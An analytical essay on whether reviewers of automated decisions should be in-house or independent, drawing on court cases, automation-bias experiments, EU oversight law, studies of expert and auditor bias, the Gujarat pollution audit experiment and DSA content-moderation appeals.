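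The Supreme Court held that MetLife had a conflict of interest and upheld a ruling that set aside its refusal of Glenn's claim. But it treated the conflict as one factor among several. The Court said the conflict would matter less, perhaps "to the vanishing point", if an insurer separated its claims staff from people interested in its finances, or penalised inaccurate decisions whichever side they favoured. The judgment supports good internal safeguards, although it took an outside court to overturn the refusal in Glenn's case.

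Vermeule considers the old rule that no one should judge their own case a misleading half-truth. Impartiality can be expensive and can sacrifice expertise, so he argues that we should ask whether a conflict is avoidable and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. In 1975, for example, the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then judge them, partly because banning this would have invalidated many procedures that worked well. Vermeule also points out that players in local tennis tournaments often call their own lines in the early rounds, with referees only for the decisive ones. Supporters of outside review want a similar arrangement, with outsiders reviewing only serious cases.

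### Reputation and liability

MetLife argued that insurers have every reason to be accurate because customers and regulators punish those who handle claims badly. The Court answered that the employer, not the employee, chooses the insurer, and may care more about low rates than accurate decisions. The people at risk when an AI system misses a case may have even less influence because some are not customers at all, such as a neighbour whose flat burns down because of a heater someone else bought on the marketplace.

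Reputation can still narrow the gap. If a missed danger cost the marketplace €300,000 in lost business on top of its €200,000 share of the harm, its threshold would fall from 10% to 4%. To bring the threshold down to 0.5%, the lost business would have to reach €3.8 million, almost four times the harm. Anyone who argues that market pressure is enough to keep firms careful therefore needs evidence that they expect losses on this scale. For critics to show that firms are dropping cases between the two thresholds, someone has to examine files that the firms have closed.

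### What outsiders do not know

Outsiders lack the knowledge that employees gain by working with a system, and Vermeule notes that people with a stake in a decision have the strongest incentive to inform themselves. The firm's staff could prepare the case file and explain it to an outsider, who would then decide. But the firm would then control the information, so the outsider would need the right to demand the original records.

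Outsiders can be useful even if they are less accurate than employees. In the example, the marketplace acts on none of the 1,000 flags that have a 4% chance of being right, so an outsider who missed half of the dangerous heaters would still prevent €20 million of harm. When the chance is above 10%, the marketplace would have acted anyway, and the same outsider would make matters worse. Supporters of outside review therefore have to show that a kind of case falls in the gap, and opponents have to show that outsiders make enough mistakes to cancel the benefit. The comparison should also include any biases outsiders may have.

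### Privacy

A false alarm costs more when the flag concerns a person. Suppose a mistaken referral costs an innocent person €20,000 in distress, legal fees and lost work. With the other figures unchanged, the public's threshold rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%. At about €106,000, it reaches 10%, and the firm that seemed too reluctant to act is right to hold back. Opponents of outside referral have to argue that the harm to innocent people is this large, or that some intrusions are wrong regardless of what they prevent. Supporters also have to count that harm, which a firm's critics can easily leave out because the firm does not bear it.

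A firm could send serious cases to an outside review body with a duty of confidentiality, which would read the file without names and decide whether a referral to the police is justified. This is still a disclosure, but a much smaller one than telling the police directly, and it might protect people from a firm that reports too much because it fears a fine.

### Who chooses the cases?

If the marketplace decides which flags are serious enough to send out, it can apply its 10% threshold at that stage, and the outside reviewer will never see the 1,000 flags it dropped. Outside review therefore needs someone other than the firm to set the rule for sending cases out, or to check the cases the firm keeps.

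On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large AI companies to have annual independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The act also adds requirements to report risks from AI models, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). An annual audit comes too late for most escalated cases, but auditors who could open a random sample of closed case files could estimate how many real dangers a company had dismissed.

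## The case that authority, time and information matter more than the employer

Supporters of in-house and outside review both assume that a reviewer's answer depends largely on who employs her. A third group doubts this. They point out that many reviewers have only minutes or seconds for a case, see only what the system shows them, or cannot change a result they disagree with. If an insurer sent its flagged claims to an independent adjuster under the same conditions, he would probably let through about as many wrong refusals as the insurer's own staff do. The third group would therefore give reviewers more time, information and authority before addressing who employs them.

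### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a suggestion because an automated system made it, even when it conflicts with one's training or with other evidence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, describes several experiments on it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on wrong assumptions about oversight. In one, published in 2023 in the journal *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with an AI system's suggested classification. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of experience. An employer gains nothing from a misread mammogram, so its interests cannot explain the errors.

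Explaining the system's reasoning does not always help. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper, and they chose less accurately when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. A simpler remedy is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the system's, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) calls cognitive forcing. The insurer could do this without changing who employs its reviewers.

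Frequent agreement with a system does not prove automation bias. An external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Careful officers would agree just as often with a system that was right 95% of the time. The Dutch authority suggests planting errors in the queue to tell careful reviewers from deferential ones.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

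Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. The full results are in Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. A shorter account, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, explains the method.

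The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, and decided how much of the proceeds of a loan to return to the lender. They then trained AI systems to predict which applicants would do well, including a "fair" version that ignored gender and nationality and a "generic" version that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less so.

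In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair system and 477 had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned the people using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

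The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, but followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. The advice still influenced them. Those who decided alone favoured women, but that preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one.

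Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals partly overrode the advice to suit their own preferences, and their oversight did not stop the generic system from discriminating. A high override rate can therefore be as misleading as a low one about how well oversight works.

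Participants in a University of Washington experiment seem to have been more compliant. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions from a simulated AI system. Their choices mirrored the system's bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants may have had little reason of their own to reject a suggestion.

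### Time

A shortage of time limits even a reviewer who wants to disagree. Suppose the insurer's screen proposes refusing every claim in her queue. Agreeing takes five minutes, but disagreeing takes 25 because she has to check the plumber's full report and justify the payment in writing. In an eight-hour day, she can overturn at most 14 refusals if she has 40 files to finish (14 × 25 + 26 × 5 = 480 minutes), and only four if she has 80.

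If 30% of the proposed refusals are wrong, and she spots every mistake at a glance, she has time to correct all 12 mistakes among the 40 files but only four of the 24 among the 80. An outside adjuster with the same 80 files could not correct any more of them, however independent he was.

Some real reviewers have far less time than this. Research quoted by the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that moderators at a large social network typically had a few seconds to decide on each post. Some insurers' doctors have reportedly spent about as little time on a medical claim.

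### Authority

Outside reviewers may be independent and still have no effect. In 2020 Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, according to EDPS.

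From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm used in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. One adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check any corrections and staff would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely overrode the algorithm. Job centres have no shareholders, so the third group can fairly say that removing the profit motive does not make oversight work.

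### What European law asks of reviewers

European law largely follows the third group's approach. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm could try to escape this rule by having an employee click "approve", so European guidelines require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must be competent, have the authority to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data. Under some of the exceptions, a firm may let a system decide alone, but the person affected can then ask for human intervention.

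The Dutch Data Protection Authority turned these requirements into questions a firm can ask about its reviewers, such as how long they have for each decision and whether they suffer for overriding the system. It consulted on a draft in March 2025 and published the final guidance on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In an example from the draft that is close to the invented case, an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The authority says such interests may obstruct meaningful intervention. It says training should not encourage reviewers to adjust their decisions to suit the organisation, but does not suggest that reviewers should work for someone else.

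The EU's AI Act sets similar conditions for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to make effective oversight possible. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that overseers should be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires deploying firms to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves the firms free to organise their own resources. The article does not mention time, though "support" could include it.

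Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them shortly before that date. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 for some AI in regulated products where other EU law protects people at least as well.

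None of these provisions requires the reviewer to be independent of the deploying firm. The strictest covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deploying firm acts on it, with some exceptions. Both need competence, training and authority, but both can be employees of the firm. EU lawmakers could have required more, as they did in the GDPR's protections for data protection officers.

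### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer without time or authority can still take the blame. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure, protecting the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

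Suppose a newspaper reports that the insurer wrongly refused hundreds of claims. The insurer replies that a trained adjuster checked every one, and disciplines the recruit who had 80 files a day. But other people chose the thresholds, her workload and the design of the screen. Blaming her is unfair and lets the insurer avoid fixing what caused the mistakes. The EDPS recommends asking why the system produced more alerts than a person could manage before asking why the person missed one.

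Some operators deserve part of the blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's design did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention.

Fear of blame can make reviewers more deferential to the system. If the recruit wrongly overrides it, the mistake is hers alone, but if she wrongly agrees with it, she can point to the score. An outside reviewer who worries about his reputation might reason the same way. He may also be more useful than an employee for deflecting blame from the firm, because the firm can say that an independent expert approved its decisions.

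Ben Green had criticised oversight rules on similar grounds in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argued that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. He proposed that government agencies should have to justify an algorithm and obtain democratic approval before using it. The EDPS now recommends similar public evaluation and approval before deployment, in addition to human oversight.

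### Who sets the conditions?

Critics of the third group reply that the employer sets reviewers' conditions, because the firm decides whether a reviewer gets 40 files or 80. In the example above, a second reviewer would halve the workload and allow 20 more wrong refusals to be corrected each day. If the average claim is €3,000, those corrections would cost the insurer €60,000 a day on top of the extra salary. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to keep its reviewers short of time, and it can do so without telling them how to decide. Clyde (2021) made a related argument in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, that content moderators work within a structure their employers designed and carry responsibility without power.

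Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, supports the critics. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were supposed to check the notices and could in theory override the system, but many processed them without a proper review. Internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Managers had set those targets and the government stood to collect the money, though to employees the problem might have looked like a shortage of time.

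The Joint Research Centre's study also contains some evidence about employers. In interviews and workshops after the experiment, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. This finding can seem better established than it is because EDPS reports it alongside the experiment with 1,400 people, which compared types of AI advice, not employers. Thirteen volunteers describing their attitudes are weak evidence about reviewers in general. But if they are typical, giving reviewers more time and authority would partly make them better at serving the firm.

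The AI Act does little about conditions that a deploying firm creates. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, and argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deploying firm decides how many cases the reviewer has to clear.

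The Polish job centres remain a good example for the third group, because the advisers' workload and lack of training would have hampered anyone. But managers discouraged overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, so the advisers lacked independence as well as time. EDPS combines the two approaches, asking for adequate time, training and authority as well as regular external audits of how reviewers work. It also describes a proposal to limit or rotate the terms of people in oversight roles, so that they do not come to share the institution's interests.

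An auditor with access to the insurer's logs could look for signs of self-interest in the reviewers' working conditions. An insurer that only wanted to save on wages would probably give reviewers equally little time for every kind of decision, while one that wanted to keep wrong refusals in place would make refusals harder to overturn than payments, by allowing less time or requiring more paperwork. The need to prevent fraud might justify some of that difference, but the insurer would have to show how much.

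## Whether being paid by one side changes expert judgement

Supporters of in-house review assume that a flat salary and a secure job can keep an employer's interests from influencing a reviewer's judgement, and supporters of outside review doubt it. Experiments provide better evidence than asking reviewers, who may not notice what has influenced them. Some experiments give identical cases to people working for different sides, and others change auditors' pay and then check their reports. The participants were forensic psychologists, accountants, students and pollution auditors, not reviewers of AI decisions.

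### Biased judgement and deliberate concealment

An employer's interests can bias a reviewer's judgement or lead her to deliberately conceal what she knows. Either could lead the insurer's reviewer to refuse the claim for the ruined floor, which would cost the householder €9,000. She might focus on a remark about old staining in the plumber's report, pay little attention to the joint that gave way, and sincerely conclude that the leak was slow. Or she might realise that the joint burst and refuse the claim anyway.

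The threat of a fine or dismissal can deter concealment, because the reviewer knows what she is hiding, but it does much less about a bias she has not noticed. In Tirole's model, a supervisor knowingly hides proof in return for a reward. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the unnoticed process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

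### Forensic experts who scored the same offenders

American courts often hear from psychologists about how likely a sex offender is to reoffend, and either side may hire one. Studies of real cases had found that experts tended to favour the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such studies cannot show why. Lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way, in which case working for one side does not change the experts' judgement.

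In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which researchers, rather than lawyers, decided which side each expert worked for. They offered experienced psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on risk assessment in exchange for doing some paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The researchers led some experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. All 108 experts then scored the same four offenders on two tests. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits and leaves a lot to judgement, such as whether someone is superficially charming. The Static-99R relies more on recorded facts, such as age and past convictions.

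Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on the PCL-R, which runs from 0 to 40, than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was more than six points in nearly a third of the pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert. Allegiance affected Static-99R scores less. The difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a post republished by the campaign group RSOL Wisconsin.

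The experiment is good evidence that taking a side can change an expert's scores. But it had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether one side's experts were further from the truth than the other's. The researchers also hinted that more work might follow if the consultation went well, so the experts may have been motivated by loyalty, the fee or the hope of another fee. A salaried reviewer would share only some of these motives.

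A survey of 109 evaluators supports the same conclusion. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to report Static-99R results in ways that conveyed the lowest risk, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. This is weaker evidence, because people who favour low estimates may choose defence work.

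### Attempts to reproduce the effect

Later experiments on mock experts have had mixed results. Sauerland and colleagues produced the bias by giving participants letters that argued the case of the defence or the prosecution. Arbiyah and colleagues then used the same letters and materials but could not reproduce it. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes both attempts and adds a third.

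One study recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how to assess the credibility of witness statements. Each read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and then the same ambiguous file about suspected child abuse. On average, participants working for the defence rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 out of 100, compared with 27 for those working for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 for those working for the court. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

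Participants' side did affect which evidence they considered most important. Otzipka and Volbert scored each person's chosen evidence from −1, if all of it favoured the defence, to +1, if all of it favoured the victim's side. Defence experts averaged 0.19 lower than the victim's experts, a barely significant difference. Half the participants had used a structured method that required them to test each piece of evidence against three competing explanations, but it made no significant difference.

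This is not a clear failure to replicate. Otzipka and Volbert wanted 206 participants but had 159, so they could easily have missed a small effect. German experts must also rule out other explanations before they call a statement credible, which probably kept everyone's ratings low. On the other hand, the letters from each side contained arguments as well as naming the client, so even in the experiments that found an effect, part of it may have come from the argument people read first. An insurer's reviewer is in a similar position if the screen opens with the system's reasons for refusing.

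### Auditors and agents with a reason to be accurate

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set a client's interests aside when they benefit from being accurate. They began with 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, but nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the rest to imagine that an outside investor had hired them to appraise the company's accounts. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

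An investor mostly wants to know the truth, so this comparison is closer to one between partisan and neutral experts than the forensic comparison is. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be cautious. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and they signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The two groups' valuations of the companies did not differ significantly.

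The next experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients on the value of a company, then gave the researchers a private valuation. The researchers told them to be impartial and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of a valuation by a panel of experts. The experts had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but their estimates of the bias add up to only about $1 million, while the gap between the two sides was almost $8 million.

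Some agents received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. However, the experiment had only 56 agents split among three kinds of pay, so it could have missed a moderate effect and does not show that pay doesn't matter.

A further experiment gives better evidence about flat pay, because every agent received $9 whatever the client's result. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $16.5 million on average, compared with $11.3 million for buyers' agents. The agents were also overconfident. When offered the chance, 57% bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts' valuation, but only 25% of all agents were that close.

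These results are evidence against the premise that a flat salary is enough to make a reviewer neutral. They are weaker evidence against in-house review as a whole, because the agents had spent the session helping a client bargain and may have wanted to stay consistent with their own advice. A reviewer in a separate complaints unit has not argued the insurer's side before she opens the file. The stakes were also small, and nobody risked punishment for a dishonest valuation. Moore and colleagues acknowledge the lack of punishment, but doubt that distant penalties would offset the immediate influence of a client.

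### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator, which could shut factories down. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from an outside firm, which they chose and paid themselves. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and water.

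The audit system had formal safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

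The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
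- **Rechecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Rewards for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges recheck some of those factories too, which let them compare reports with actual pollution under both systems.

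### What changed in the reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the rechecked readings fell in that range. This pattern looks more like deliberate concealment than biased judgement. An honest auditor might misread a borderline sample, but would not keep finding borderline samples at factories that were far over or far below the limit.

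Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings as within the limit about 29 percentage points more often than the rechecks showed. The reform cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80%, but some misreporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of smoke readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Duflo and colleagues compared each audit firm that worked under both systems at once with itself, covering nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second. Auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules, which changed their incentives. The improvement is therefore not explained by better auditors joining the reformed system.

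### What changed in the factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the reform. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall reduction depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest readings, their estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

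The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest factories had cut their pollution, but most of them remained over the limit. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power or water more than 70% of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports therefore led factories to cut pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

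### Why no single part of the reform can take the credit

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because they had too few factories to test each part separately. Some parts also depend on others. If auditors received more money but nobody checked their readings, they could keep the extra and go on inventing numbers. If someone checked the readings but factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win work. Random assignment alone might fail if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

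There is only suggestive evidence about the effects of individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the rewards for accuracy began. Auditors working under the old system also reported more accurately after a recent recheck of one of their factories. But neither comparison was randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the results.

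The experiment supports each side less clearly than it first appears to. Both groups of auditors were outsiders, so it did not compare external review with in-house review. It showed that outsiders can misreport on a large scale when the firm chooses and pays them. Kofman and Lawarree's assumption that external auditors never collude would have been badly wrong in Gujarat. The same problem could arise when AI developers hire their own evaluators.

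An insurer could copy part of the reform without sending any claims outside. It could assign files to reviewers at random, have someone else decide a sample of them again, and reward accuracy in both directions. It could not copy the central pool, because it would still provide the money and choose who rechecks the decisions. The results also come from one industry in one state over two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that rechecks might work less well over time if checkers began colluding with auditors.

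### When disclosing a conflict makes advice worse

A simpler remedy is to tell people about the conflict so they can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this can backfire. In their experiment, detailed in Cain's dissertation of the same name, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Estimators saw six jars of coins briefly from about three feet away and earned more for guessing their values accurately. Advisers examined each jar closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some estimators about this conflict.

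The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict kept hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by another $4. Estimators discounted it somewhat more, but not enough to make up for the increase. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they said, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

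In the table, the average estimate under disclosure was almost exactly right because guesses that were too high cancelled out those that were too low, but individual estimates were further off. Students generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their estimates closer to the true value. This makes the coin experiment an awkward test of how much disclosure harms people, though it still shows that disclosure made the advice more extreme.

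Cain therefore ran another version with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh and kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average, compared with $236,000 from those with a hidden conflict of interest and $255,000 from those who had to disclose it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but Cain reports that disclosure affected people's earnings much as it had before.

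Other experiments have found that feedback, penalties and professional norms can make disclosure work better. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. They argue that bias in medicine is often unintentional and harder to spot. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the distinction is sensible. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition would not help a householder, because she cannot choose her reviewer.

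She cannot discount a refusal either. A letter saying that the reviewer works for the insurer helps her mainly if it prompts her to appeal. The appeal body could then allow for the insurer's interest when it reads the file, but this is difficult. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was much too high or too low. Warning them that someone had chosen the number to mislead them did not significantly reduce its influence.

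### How far the results apply to salaried reviewers

The most obvious difference between the forensic experts and a salaried reviewer is pay. The experts earned a fee from one side and could hope for another, while the reviewer earns the same whichever way she decides. The results for agents paid a flat $9 suggest that a fixed salary would not make her neutral, but those agents were working for a particular person. Agents who never met their client leaned towards the client's interests by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for agents who sat beside their client or got to know them. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, keeping the reviewer away from the claims department would help, in addition to paying her a fixed salary.

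The forensic experts scored four offenders and the agents valued one company, whereas a reviewer may decide the same kind of case thousands of times. She could learn from her mistakes if somebody told her about them, or she could get used to refusing. On the platform that flags 4,000 cases a day, even a shift of two percentage points towards the firm, a quarter of the gap among the accountants, would change 80 decisions a day. Having many similar decisions also makes random rechecks more informative, because a pattern that is invisible in ten files may be clear in a thousand.

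Caseload probably determines where bias does the most harm. A moderator with a few seconds for each post has little time to look for reasons that suit her employer and is more likely to accept the system's suggestion. A reviewer with an hour to consider an ambiguous file is more like the experts scoring the PCL-R. If so, employers would influence judgement most in the slow, serious cases that supporters of outside review want sent to outsiders, while thresholds and workloads would matter more for the rest.

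An insurer could test this on its own reviewers by giving them the same old claims and telling half of them that their employer would have to pay and the other half that a rival would. If it also gave some reviewers five minutes per claim and others half an hour, it could compare the effect of the employer's stake with the effect of time.

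## Content moderation: platform reviewers compared with outside appeal bodies

Social media platforms employ many people to review the decisions of AI systems. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to review users' complaints about their decisions themselves (Article 20) and lets users take disputes to an outside body (Article 21). Figures for both routes are public, so content moderation is one of the few fields where anyone can compare in-house and external review.

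### One removed post

Suppose a knife-maker in Liège posts a photograph of a new chef's knife on Instagram, and an AI system mistakes it for a weapon advertisement and removes it without human review. Instagram's owner, Meta, has almost no money at stake in the photograph, but paying someone to look again costs money. Meta therefore gains from handling complaints cheaply, whether or not they are justified.

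Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, a knife-maker whose photograph Meta removed has at least six months to complain, free of charge. If her complaint shows that the removal was wrong, Meta must restore the photograph. It must also give reasons for its decision and tell her about the outside appeal bodies. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and Meta may not leave them to automation alone.

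This may not guarantee that a person will look at the knife-maker's photograph, although it sounds as if it does. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that staff can supervise the complaint system as a whole without examining every complaint. They also think this would work better, because overworked moderators are prone to automation bias. They would prefer a smaller, better-paid staff to study representative samples and correct the system, and people who lose their whole account to get a proper human hearing. That might prevent many future mistakes, but the knife-maker would get her photograph back only if the software reversed its decision or her case happened to be in the sample.

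A person who did review the knife-maker's complaint might have seen the knife but not her explanation that she sells to restaurants. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal, RTÉ reported. Meta has since agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission made these commitments binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

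If Meta rejects her complaint, she can go to a dispute settlement body, an organisation that a national regulator has certified to hear such cases. The law does not require her to complain to Meta first, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine of these bodies.

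If she chooses Appeals Centre Europe, which is based in Dublin, the Centre asks Meta for the photograph, checks whether the removal followed Meta's own rules, interpreted with reference to human rights, and sends its decision to both sides. A photographer in Czechia submitted a dispute to the Centre in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

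The Centre's independence therefore extends to how a platform applies its rules, but much less to what the rules are. This is a large limit because platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, rather than because the content was illegal.

### The published figures

Users have appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems since the DSA took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These almost 50 million reversals show that in-house review is more than a formality, but they are weak evidence of whether reviewers can resist their employer's interests, because restoring a post such as a photograph of a knife does a platform very little harm.

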